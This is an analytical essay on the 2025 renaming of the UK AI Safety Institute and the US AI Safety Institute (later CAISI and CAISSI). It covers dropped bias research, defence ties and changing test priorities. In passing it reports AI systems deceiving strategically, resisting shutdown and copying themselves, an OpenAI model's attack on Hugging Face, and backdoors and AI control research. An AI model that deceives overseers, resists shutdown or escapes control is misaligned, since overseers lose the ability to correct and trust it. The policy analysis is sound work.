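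That is a large effect, and the researchers chose career advice because it could affect what a user earns. But it is a single example, and AISI did not publish an average across all the profiles. AISI also warned that its summit demonstrations, which included the bias work, were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust research.

Neither study involved training data. If tests show that a model treats two teenagers differently, examining its training data might help explain why. The promised tool does not appear in the evaluations paper or in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024).

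By then the institute was already turning from bias to other subjects. AISI said in the evaluations paper that it planned to follow the bias studies with work on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning how AI influences what people feel and believe. The results it announced in May 2024 came from tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and autonomous systems, with nothing on societal impacts. When Ilott and Leung reviewed the first year in November, they listed "the impacts on society" among the test suites, but the danger they described was that AI might "persuade and manipulate populations". Bias had faded from the institute's public reports well before February 2025, and before Labour took office in July 2024, as the continuity explanation predicts.

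Kyle could therefore have said truthfully that bias had become a minor subject. Instead, he and his ministry worded the point differently from text to text. In the press release and the letter, the institute "will not focus" on bias, which suggests a decision about the future. In the written statement, its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, which describes the present and leaves room for a small project. In Munich, Kyle said that the staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they were scientists and not politicians. But the career-advice study had required little political judgement. The researchers changed the parents' jobs, kept everything else the same and counted the answers. Calling the difference unfair is a judgement, but few people would dispute it.

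All four texts pair bias with freedom of speech. None of the founding texts had listed freedom of speech as a subject, and the closest they came was disinformation. Scientists have little reason to rule out work that nobody had planned, but a politician might do it to reassure people who suspected that "safety" meant policing opinions. The Center for AI Policy suggested something similar on the day of the renaming, when it wrote that some people now took AI safety to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". The pairing is some of the best evidence in the British texts for the realignment explanation, but it doesn't show whether Kyle was thinking of voters at home or a foreign government.

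Two British organisations objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that decisions about what data goes into AI models would pass to the most powerful internet platforms.

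Kyle (2025) replied in his letter to Onwurah that his ministry was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported developing remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerned adopting AI responsibly across the economy. So the government had not abandoned the subject. But Kyle did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias before release, and the institute had been unusual in having pre-release access.

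Publicly forbidding neglected research also makes it harder to resume than ending it would. A team that has only lost interest in bias can return to it when a worrying model appears, but after February 2025 a researcher who wanted to do so would have had to explain why the minister's press release did not apply.

### Loss of control

In its press release of 14 February, the government described the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications" and gave weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Because these all involve human perpetrators, a reader could easily have concluded that the institute would no longer study systems that escape human control.

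On the same day, however, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was referring particularly to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people can. This was stronger language than the government had used at the institute's launch in 2023, when it called loss of control the most unlikely of the risks. In his letter and written statement, Kyle repeated a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that dangers might come "from the models themselves".

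The press release may have differed because the ministry wanted a simple story about crime and national security, but the reason is unclear. It shaped the first reports because journalists had it before Kyle spoke. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025), a Press Association article, appeared four minutes after midnight on the day of the speech. It reported Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" alongside the ministry's exclusion of bias. It also said that the institute "currently" covered societal impacts, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the strength of safeguards. The word "currently" could suggest that the institute was about to drop all three.

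The Center for AI Policy reached a similar conclusion. It accepted that a name change "can be just that", but saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in this one. It pointed out that AI systems had already deceived strategically and resisted being shut down, and it feared the harm a malfunction could do in water management, electricity grids, financial markets or on a battlefield.

In his speech, Kyle answered the part of this criticism about deception and control, but he said less about ordinary malfunctions. He mentioned that Britain was putting AI into critical infrastructure but promised no tests of whether a model would work reliably there. DSIT had not clearly promised such tests in 2023 either. Its definition of safety included accidents, but its planned tests for loss of control were about abilities such as deception and self-copying, which a model does not need in order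 to give a grid operator the wrong number. The Center for AI Policy was describing a real gap, but one that predated the renaming.

Another critic complained on the same day that too little had changed. Ayesha Bhatti, in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), accused the government of "doubling down on the Institute's focus on narrow AI risk". She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. Her criticism is evidence for the continuity explanation, because she had no interest in defending the institute and still thought the minister had chosen to keep its existing focus. It also counts a little against co-option, since she wanted a body to promote adoption and did not think the government had created one.

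### What was new in February 2025

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. The institute would run it jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to research crime and security issues that could harm British citizens. The team would study how to prevent abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. Kyle told the Munich audience that reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes them, had quadrupled in a year. He also described criminals who had used live deepfakes in a video call to steal $25 million.

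The founding texts contain nothing comparable. DSIT listed "cyber-criminality" in 2023, but not fraud or child abuse. In the evaluations paper, AISI illustrated the dangers of autonomous systems with one AI agent that attempted a phishing attack and another that carried out insider trading in a simulation. Even after the renaming, AISI called child abuse material an "emerging area" in its research agenda. This priority was therefore not among those the staff had "always" focused on. Adding it served a domestic aim, since protection from crime was one of the purposes the government gave for its Plan for Change. The change does not particularly support the idea that defence interests had taken over.

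The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is harder to date. On 14 February, Kyle and his ministry said that the institute "will" partner or collaborate with the laboratory. On 24 February, he told Onwurah in the present tense that the two "collaborate closely", but the written statement of the same day still said that the institute "will partner" with Dstl. Either the cooperation began within those ten days, or it predated the announcement, or one of the tenses was wrong.

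Earlier documents show some contact between the institute and Dstl. In 2023 DSIT expected the institute to draw on the expertise of the "defence and national security community", though it did not name Dstl. On 25 November 2024, nearly three months before the renaming, the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a joint programme to assess how AI affects national security. Its partners included Dstl, the AI Safety Institute, GCHQ and several universities, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. The foreign office minister Stephen Doughty (2024) confirmed in *Laboratory for AI Security Research* that the Ministry of Defence would take part. Membership of the same programme doesn't prove that the institute and Dstl had already begun the joint work Kyle announced, which was to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities"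 of frontier AI.

This phrase matters to the co-option explanation. In the press release, the government described the two bodies as assessing "risks", but Kyle spoke of "capabilities" in Munich and in his letter. DSIT's use of "dual-use" in 2023 suggests the work was meant to protect people from misuse, but Kyle described no limits on what defence scientists could do with the findings. AI Now's suspicion was reasonable but went further than the wording, which does not mention using frontier AI in military systems.

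A later answer to Parliament describes a more definite role for the Ministry of Defence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in January 2026 that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence set the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that DSIT did not. A defence body therefore helped to set them, which is one of the co-option explanation's predictions. However, it shared the decision with three civilian departments, the thresholds were for weapons risks and not for buying military AI, and Narayan did not say that the arrangement was new.

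Kyle's third announcement was an order to test AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which are the numbers it learns in training. DSIT had already put open-source systems in scope for testing in 2023. AISI repeated this in 2024, when it said that it chose models by their likely risk, judged partly by the computing power used to train them and how many people would be able to use them. Neither had excluded any country. Kyle added a public instruction to pay attention to a model's origin. He said that American companies had taken the lead on security risks but that Britain needed to examine all models regardless of jurisdiction. He did not name China as a target, though he had begun the speech by citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI could advance. His order couldn't oblige a foreign company to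 hand over an unreleased model.

### Independence and the audience for results

In the founding documents, DSIT had promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" and "publicly accountable", and in 2024 AISI called itself "an independent evaluator". None of the four texts of February 2025 contains a similar promise, a difference that drew less attention. Kyle's written statement instead described the work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies, and the government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. Kyle also assured the Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

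This is the strongest support in the British wording for the co-option explanation, but it is a change of emphasis. The founding paper already planned for company staff to work at the institute on secondment, and DSIT had already ruled out any part in release decisions. The paper also argued that safer AI would lead to wider adoption, much as Kyle argued that businesses will use only technology they can trust. A government can also leave out the word "independent" without giving up independence. Still, people who worry about a close relationship with industry had less to hold the institute to after February 2025.

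The audience for the results also narrowed, more gradually. In 2023 DSIT planned to "make its work available to the world", while sharing test results only where this was safe and appropriate. In February 2024 AISI aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. That November, Ilott and Leung explained that many of the results contained sensitive material. Kyle then said that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of the tests he had ordered and would share them with its allies. Secrecy may be justified when a finding would help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to justify for findings about a model's general reliability.

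### How far wording can settle the question

Two job adverts are probably better evidence of continuity than anything Kyle said. AISI's *About the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's mission was to assess and mitigate risks such as cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical and biological threats, "large-scale societal disruptions" and loss of control. AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, published under the new name, gave the same list but replaced "advancing AI safety" with "advancing AI security". Neither advert lists bias. An employer has some reason to be accurate, because new staff soon find out what the job involves. But a recruiter may just have changed one word in an old advert.

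Ministers also kept using the old vocabulary. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that advancing "the scientific field of AI safety" would help Britain prepare for advanced AI. His choice of phrase suggests that the government did not intend to abandon the idea of AI safety when it dropped the word from the institute's name.

These documents are good evidence of what ministers were willing to promise in public, so the exclusion of bias matters even if research on it had already declined. They offer little evidence of motive, because the statement of 24 February is consistent with renaming the institute either to please Washington or to give it a more accurate name. They also don't show how the institute divided its staff between subjects, or whether a defence official ever relied on its results when choosing a system to buy.

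## What American official texts said before and after

The US renaming was less of a break with Biden-era policy than its vocabulary suggests. The Biden administration had already given the US centre much of its security work, and one of the phrases most closely associated with Howard Lutnick comes from a Biden memorandum. The vocabulary itself seems to have changed more than it did in Britain. In Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025, "safety" appears only in the institute's old name, while "security" and "secure" recur throughout.

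### What Biden asked for

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It begins with eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", which Biden said required testing systems before use. He named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. Other principles cover innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

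The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and explain how developers should red-team their models. Biden's definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so testers following it would have looked for bias as well as hacking ability.

Biden's order also covered loss of control. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyber-attacks, and escaping human control through deception. Developers of such models had to give the Commerce Department the results of their red-team tests. Until officials set other criteria, this applied to any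 model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The institute itself could not demand such results, and the requirement lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision, which NIST summarised in two principles: "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Lutnick also appealed to science, calling the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of his statement. But he complained that standards had held innovators back, while NIST had presented safety as necessary for useful innovation.

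### Security before Trump returned

In October 2024, a White House national security memorandum made the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, the "primary United States Government point of contact" with private AI developers. Lutnick was repeating existing policy when he promised in June 2025 that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact", which weakens the phrase as evidence for the co-option explanation. But the purpose of the contact changed. In 2024, the White House wanted it to help the institute test models for safety, security and trustworthiness before and after release, whereas Lutnick wanted it to support testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

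The memorandum told the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of cyber threats. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. These tests were to assess, among other things, whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

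The institute also had duties that had little to do with weapons. Its voluntary testing was to address privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression "as appropriate". It had to write guidance on social risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others, and report to the president each year on its findings and whether safeguards had worked. The deadlines for the first tests and the first report fell in the spring and summer of 2025, after Trump took office.

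The White House wrote that the institute's responsibilities "do not extend" to evaluating AI for the government's own national security uses. Agencies considering such a use had to evaluate the AI themselves. In June 2025 Lutnick neither repeated this limit nor removed it. He said CAISI would develop and conduct evaluations with bodies including the Department of Defense, but he did not ask it to judge whether a model was fit for military use.

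The institute had also begun working with defence agencies before the renaming. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". They planned to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together.

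NIST wrote that the work would help to "maintain American leadership in AI development" and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. Trump had won the election two weeks earlier, but NIST said that the taskforce put into practice the October memorandum, which the White House had issued before the vote. This is some evidence that the institute was not just trying to make itself useful to the next government. NIST later added a note that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI, the institute's new name, and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

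### New wording for research partners

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review all policies and other actions taken under Biden's revoked order. Within weeks, NIST was changing the language of the institute's research, though the institute kept its old name until June.

In early March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of outside organisations. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged them to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in AI models, especially behaviour related to gender, race, age and economic inequality. Biometric Update linked the change to the administration's aim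 of reducing "ideological bias".

The account is second-hand and quotes only a few phrases of the agreement. If it is accurate, it is strong evidence for the realignment explanation, because NIST removed both "safety" and "fairness", treating them as part of the same political vocabulary. British ministers, by contrast, excluded bias but kept referring to AI safety. The American wording also changed three months before Lutnick's announcement, so the research objectives had begun to change before the name did.

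### Lutnick's six tasks

The U.S. Department of Commerce listed six tasks for CAISI in Lutnick's statement. Most have some precedent in the Biden texts, but the emphasis on foreign rivals was new.

| Task in June 2025 | Nearest equivalent under Biden | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards | NIST guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Kept, but for security only |
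| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Voluntary, unclassified tests, with autonomy and civil rights in scope | Kept for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Benchmarks of general ability, with no instruction to compare countries | Mostly new |
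| Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None in the institute's instructions | New |
| Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence bodies | The TRAINS Taskforce and the 2024 memorandum | Kept |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensure US dominance of AI standards | Cooperation with other countries on common approaches | New aim for an existing international role |

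Lutnick left out autonomy, bias, privacy, harassment and accidents. He also left out ways to authenticate AI-generated content, which had been one of the institute's first tasks. The memorandum had referred to freedom of expression, which Lutnick didn't mention, although he said that the government had long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

That complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest of his statement. Lutnick said that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards", then promised in the next sentence that their systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The institute had also been unable to limit anyone, because its tests and guidelines were voluntary. The compulsory part of Biden's programme was the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which no longer existed.

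The international task is the best evidence for the co-option explanation in the American texts. Foreign regulation can cost American developers money, and Lutnick asked a body that tests their models to argue against it on their behalf. Biden had also wanted the United States to lead, but he spoke of promoting "common approaches to shared challenges" and of working with other countries, including competitors. In 2024, the institute was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. Realignment can explain the new task equally well, since Trump's government opposed burdens on American companies and could have set the task without the companies controlling the centre.

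Testing foreign models can protect the public. For example, it could warn a hospital or power company, before it installs the software, of a backdoor, which is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when a particular trigger appears. But Lutnick also asked the centre to "enhance U.S. innovation" and ensure American dominance, which gives it a motive to judge Chinese models more harshly than American ones. Publishing its methods would let outsiders check whether it does.

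The language was milder inside NIST. A week after the announcement, the agency's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change to its advisory committee. His slides, *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), described CAISI as industry's main contact for testing and research and did not mention censorship, adversaries or dominance. The omission may mean little, since slides are short, but the description he gave the committee's scientists and engineers would nearly have fitted the old institute.

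### What counts as a demonstrable risk

Lutnick said that CAISI's tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable", which could mean at least two things.

It could mean that the harm has already happened. This would exclude most catastrophic risks from AI, including some on Lutnick's own list. For example, an agency tests whether a model can help with biological weapons so that it can act before anyone uses the model to cause an epidemic. More plausibly, he meant that testers can show the dangerous ability in an experiment, as they do in capability evaluations.

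Under that second meaning, loss of control can be a demonstrable risk. Testers can put a model in a simulated office, give it a reason to deceive its supervisor and record what it does. They can also test whether it copies itself to another machine, given the chance. The results are harder to interpret than a score on a hacking task because a model may behave differently in a simulation, but this is also true of many tests for weapons risks. Bias is also demonstrable in this sense, as the UK institute's career-advice study showed.

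So the adjective alone excludes less than it seems to. Lutnick's examples are more informative. The White House memorandum had named four risks: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. Lutnick gave the first three as examples, but not autonomy. He wrote "such as", so the centre could still study autonomy, but a manager short of staff would have good reason to start with the risks Lutnick had named.

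The word "demonstrable" may also discourage work on what future models could do. Biden's order had required the Department of Energy to build tools for assessing "near-term extrapolations" of current abilities. Such forecasts give a government time to prepare, but nobody can demonstrate an ability that no model yet has. If CAISI had to wait for a demonstration, it could warn of a danger only once a dangerous model existed.

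The omission of autonomy has been harder to defend since the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face demonstrated loss of control. Lutnick also gave the centre a reason to return to part of the subject when he asked it to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign systems. Some of the methods for finding hidden behaviour that a Chinese developer put into a model may also work on an American model that learned by itself to deceive.

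### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. NIST noted that the plan named it in "a large number of recommended policy actions".

Several of the plan's actions closely matched Lutnick's list. The plan put CAISI in charge of working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and of examining adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It also recommended that the centre study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

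The plan also included actions that were not in the June statement. CAISI would help to write guidance for federal agencies on evaluating AI systems for their own work. This is closer than general capability evaluation to the use-specific testing that Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West want, though it also helps the government to adopt AI. The plan also recommended a research programme on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and AI control (how to keep a system within limits even if it does not cooperate). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

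The programme on control shows that the administration had not rejected research on uncooperative AI systems, although Lutnick had left autonomy off his list. But the administration chose a defence agency to lead the programme, whereas Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned autonomy testing to the institute.

The plan also gave the former safety consortium a new purpose. In a later notice inviting organisations to join, NIST wrote that the plan required it to use the consortium to develop a "new measurement science". The aim was to find reliable techniques and metrics that different organisations could use to "promote the development and use of AI". Better measurement would help critics of capability evaluations as well as companies. But a test that shows a system is not ready would discourage its use, and NIST's wording barely allows for that result.

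NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, saying that the name reflected "augmented goals" but that much of the previous work would continue. The new list of interests included measurement, standards, security, investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and NIST restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. The result resembles Lutnick's list in that the government kept the work on weapons risks and added economic aims.

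### A core mission or a change of priorities

Two early commentators drew different conclusions from the June announcement. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thought the institute's core mission was continuing. According to ARI, he cited the centre's work on vulnerabilities and model evaluation and its attention to risks from both domestic and foreign models. He took this as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". ARI also traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term.

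Paulo Carvao, whose commentary appears on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, was more critical. Carvao (2025) wrote on 4 June that Lutnick had confirmed the government's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". A month later he was harsher, calling the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". In his view, the government had moved from a vision of long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

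ARI's reading fits the second and fifth of Lutnick's tasks well. Voluntary agreements, unclassified tests and cooperation with defence bodies all existed before Trump returned, and a chemist testing whether models help with nerve agents could have done much the same work under either secretary. Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity, because he was asking Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. Republican lawmakers would be more likely to support a programme they could associate with Trump than one they saw as Biden's.

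Carvao's reading better explains the omissions and the new international tasks, but his contrast is too sharp. Competitiveness was already an official aim when NIST launched the taskforce to help maintain American leadership. Public accountability was also limited, because the annual report required by the 2024 memorandum went to the president and other agencies, with no promise of publication. The older texts combined safety, rights and national advantage, while Lutnick left out rights, narrowed safety to security and gave national advantage more prominence.

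The two men were also judging different things. Carson was asking whether the centre would keep testing frontier models for serious dangers, while Carvao was asking what the government wanted the tests to achieve. The texts are evidence of considerable continuity in the testing and a real change in its purpose. This weakens the strict continuity explanation, in which only the name changed, more than it weakens the modest claim that the main security tests survived.

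### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second renaming had little to do with the centre's tasks. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella reported that the order applied to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. By 12 October Reuters was using the name CAISSI, in which the letters "AI" remain but stand for "Advancing Innovation".

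In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Trump's order defined the term much more broadly, as everything that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already called artificial intelligence. Biden's order of 2023 had used the same section. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include a spam filter. The legal meaning of the centre's subject was therefore the same as before, although the name CAISSI might suggest that it studied only machines cleverer than any person.

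The definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stayed in place for the time being. A narrower definition could matter if Congress later gave the centre duties that depended on it.

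Trump defended the term in December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super," though he added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. He had also called anyone who kept using the old term "the enemy", which gave agencies a reason to comply even if they disliked the new one. Compliance was uneven. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names.

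Such changes can be superficial, as NIST's website shows. NIST last edited *Super intelligence* (2017), its main page on the subject, the day after Trump's order. The page's heading is new, but it still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under that name, and to a proposal on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". "Trustworthy" was one of Biden's favourite words for AI, and Lutnick had not used it in his list of tasks.

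The second renaming is a reason not to read too much into the first. If "super intelligence" did not turn the centre's work towards superhuman machines, dropping "safety" need not have ended its work on safety. The first renaming is still stronger evidence of a change in the work. In June 2025 Lutnick published a new list of tasks with the name, and NIST had already told research partners to change their objectives. In September 2026 the president changed a word for the whole government, which had no connection to the centre's work. Journalists continued to describe the centre by its function. In November 2026 an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave the new official name in the text but used the older description in the headline.

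## Political timing and what other countries did

The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name only 25 days after Donald Trump's inauguration, and many observers looked for the reason in US politics. The US centre dropped the word in June 2025, four and a half months into his presidency.

### From Labour's election to Munich

Labour won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers planned a bill that would have required developers to give their models to the UK institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. This would have strengthened the institute without requiring a new name.

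On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations for using AI to raise growth. The plan recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute under that name, so Labour's enthusiasm for growth was compatible with the old name a month before Kyle dropped it. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* cites TechCrunch as saying that the government's January plan never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat", which can't be true of the Action Plan itself.

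On the weekend before the Paris summit, Kyle told The Times he was confident that Trump would not oppose a compulsory testing law (quoted in the newsletter Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*). He also confirmed that the existing voluntary agreements with developers would become mandatory. So he was already thinking about how Trump would react to British plans for the institute, and he seems to have believed that Trump would accept a more powerful institute.

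The summit took place on 10 and 11 February. The first in the series, at Bletchley Park, was called the AI Safety Summit, but France called its own the AI Action Summit, as The New World noted. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron invited AI companies to run their data centres on French nuclear power. France had chosen the summit's title before Trump took office, so at least one European government had already moved away from the word "safety".

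J.D. Vance spoke on the second day and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, a warning that Adamson and Madhani (2025) described as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI. His audience included many of the officials who had helped set up the safety institutes, but the US institute was not part of the American delegation.

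Sixty countries signed the summit's declaration, which called for AI that was open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, among other things. They included Japan, Canada, Australia, France and China, according to SiliconANGLE's *US, UK refuse to sign agreement on ‘safe’ and ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman, Tom Wells, said that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", Newsday (2025) reported. The government also complained that the declaration had not addressed "harder questions" about national safety, according to The Independent. Taken at face value, these objections mean that Britain wanted a firmer declaration, whereas Vance wanted less international regulation. But Britain may have used them as a polite cover for following the United States.

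Two days after Vance's speech, Axios (2025) learned from sources that Britain was about to rename the institute. Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", and he announced the renaming in Munich the next day.

Vance's speech probably did not cause the name change, because Kyle announced it only three days later. Kyle announced the name together with a new team run jointly with the Home Office, a defence partnership and an agreement with a large American company, and his officials must have been negotiating at least some of this before Vance spoke. A commentary published by London Business School concluded that the British government had "clearly listened to Vance", and the speech may have influenced what Kyle said in Munich. If American politics influenced the decision to change the name, the more likely cause is Trump's election victory in November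 2024, which gave ministers three months to prepare.

### The agreement with Anthropic

Kyle's ministry signed the agreement through its new Sovereign AI unit, not through the institute. The UK government said the two sides would share insights on how AI could transform public services and use the technology to pursue scientific breakthroughs. It also hoped for similar agreements with other leading developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would explore how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. In the same statement, he promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations "to ensure secure deployment".

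Proponents of the co-option explanation see this as the most suggestive coincidence in the British timeline. In 2023 the government had assigned AI testing and AI promotion to different teams. The teams were still formally separate in 2025, but the ministry now hoped to benefit from the products of a company whose models its institute tested, and it announced both relationships in one press release. A bad test result would have embarrassed the ministry as well as the company.

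The coincidence does little to explain the name, however, because the ministry could have signed the same agreement while its institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to prefer "security". The AI Now Institute (2025) cited a broader pattern, that the renaming came soon after several large AI companies had announced national security work, as Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did in November and December 2024. But such deals became so frequent that almost any date for the renaming would have been close to one.

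### Official reasons and outside guesses

Kyle and his colleagues gave several reasons for the new name besides accuracy. They said the renewed focus would protect citizens and allies, and that the change was the "logical next step" in helping Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy". In his letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) also appealed to public expectations. None of these reasons involved the United States, but ministers would be unlikely to admit it if they had changed the name to please the US president.

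Journalists linked the changes to the Trump administration more openly. On the eve of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported that Britain was reshaping its strategy "to better align with the US". Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle had struck "a very similar note" to Vance. Transformer described the renaming as primarily an attempt to "suck up to Trump".

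But Transformer added that the shift "predates Trump". It argued that in 2023 there had been overwhelming pressure to include bias and ethics in AI safety. This made catastrophic risks harder to deal with, because Republicans would block a whole package if they disliked one part of it. Calling the work on catastrophic risks "security" might keep it out of that dispute. On this account, people who cared a great deal about AI safety could have wanted the new name for their own reasons, and Trump's victory only made the case for it more urgent.

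Edits to the institute's website fit this account. According to Politico, which Transformer quotes, the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare". It also stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for testing models, and instead said testing was meant to keep the public "safe and secure". The first three edits removed language that American conservatives associated with the left. The removal of "public accountability" is harder to explain as a concession to them, since Republicans did not particularly object to accountability.

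The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, said the Paris summit had raised doubts about the institute's relevance because China, France and the United States were all concentrating on adoption. If so, Kyle may have been responding to the priorities of several governments, not just those of the United States.

These commentators all relied on the dates and on similarities between British and American language. They may well be right. Bloomberg Law and Fortune both quoted Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute, but he did not give Washington as the reason.

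### The delayed bill and the technology deal

In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the UK's planned AI bill before the summer, to try to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Onwurah said her committee had asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, whether the lack of a bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk.

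This is hard to reconcile with the confidence Kyle expressed just before Paris. He may have been too optimistic, or the American attack on regulation may have changed his colleagues' minds. It is more plausible that Vance's speech affected the bill than the name, because compulsory testing would have imposed a duty on American companies and the word "safety" did not. But if ministers were willing to postpone a law to please the US government, it is easier to believe that they also changed the name for that reason, since it was a much smaller concession.

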